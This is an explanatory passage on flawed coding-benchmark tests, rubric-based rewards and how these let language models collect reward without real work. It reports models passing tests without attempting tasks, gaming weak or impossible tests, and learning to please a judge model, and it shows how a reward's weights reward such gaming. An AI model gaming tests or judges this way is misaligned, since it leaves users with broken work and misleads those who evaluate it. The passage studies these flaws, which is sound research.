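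The audit covered the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly faulty. OpenAI then examined those in two ways, with AI agents whose findings a researcher reviewed and with five software engineers per task. The first review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The faults were mainly of four kinds:

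- tests that demand details of the implementation that the prompt never mentions;
- prompts that leave out requirements the hidden tests enforce;
- tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes;
- prompts that point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The other 445 tasks were not examined more closely, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

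The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, but a model with an 80.3% pass rate has passed 587. At least 75 of those passes must then be on broken tasks, where a pass is weak evidence that the code meets the prompt's requirements.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reviewed the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but has now withdrawn that recommendation.

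Both audits concern tests for evaluating models, but similar tests also serve as rewards in training. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training and evaluation mostly use the same setup, where the model gets a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, and passing hidden tests counts as solving it. DeepSeek's training data also included bugs from real projects, with unit tests to check the repair. A model earns nothing for working code if such tests are too strict, and full reward for unfinished code if they check too little. The audits do not show how common these faults are in training data, which companies seldom publish.

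A model may also pass the tests without attempting the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often this happened among programming solutions that passed the visible tests. After training with verifiable rewards, the highest rate was 14%, and two other models reached 10%. The models were fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

It is unclear whether stronger models do this more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that they generally do on tasks that no honest solution can pass. *SpecBench* (2026) used tasks that do have honest solutions and compared scores on visible tests with scores on hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. Both results could hold if stronger models need shortcuts less often but find them more easily when nothing else works.

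### Rubrics for tasks without a checker

No program can compare a piece of medical advice with an answer key. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead give each question its own checklist, called a rubric. Another language model writes the 7 to 20 criteria after reading a reference answer and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model then decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

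r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. The last two columns show the weights applied to two invented responses, a detailed one that recommends the full 780 and a brief one that recommends 150 and explains the risk.

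| Criterion | Weight | Detailed, unsafe | Brief, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the severity | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
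| **Reward** | | **0.51** | **0.49** |

The unsafe response earns slightly more because a weighted sum lets good working make up for a dangerous recommendation. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which did better overall. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. With a single score, though, the designer no longer sets the weights, and no formula shows how the criteria trade off.

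They compared several rewards on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria for grading responses. Every reward below uses a single score from the judge.

| What the judge received besides the response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing more than the question | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric from a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
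| A rubric from a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric from physicians | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points gained, and turning it into a rubric adds the other 4.2. Rubrics from a model did about as well as those from physicians, but only when the model had a good answer to work from, which somebody still has to supply.

The labels that set each criterion's importance did not help. In a separate comparison, rubrics without them scored 38.8%, while full rubrics scored 37.2%. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so in this experiment the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. Using one generic checklist for every question also did worse than using a separate rubric for each, because the checklist missed what each question required.

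In the main experiments, the best rubric method beat direct ratings by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure may be too high, because GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards during training and also graded the HealthBench responses in the main comparison. The models could have improved partly by learning to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The science test mostly avoids this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

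Newer work often combines rubrics with checkers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a case in which combining checkable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses both on the same response to train a model that predicts how a computer environment will react to an agent's actions. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give up to 25 points. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives 25 points or none. The final reward gives the rubric score a weight of 90% and the program's score 10%.

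The program is meant to be an objective safeguard against reward hacking, but these weights give it little influence. A prediction that averages 4 on the rubric and fails the check earns 0.9 × 20 = 18, while one that averages 3 and passes earns 0.9 × 15 + 2.5 = 16. A model therefore gains more by raising the judge's average one point, even without improving the prediction, than it loses by failing the check.
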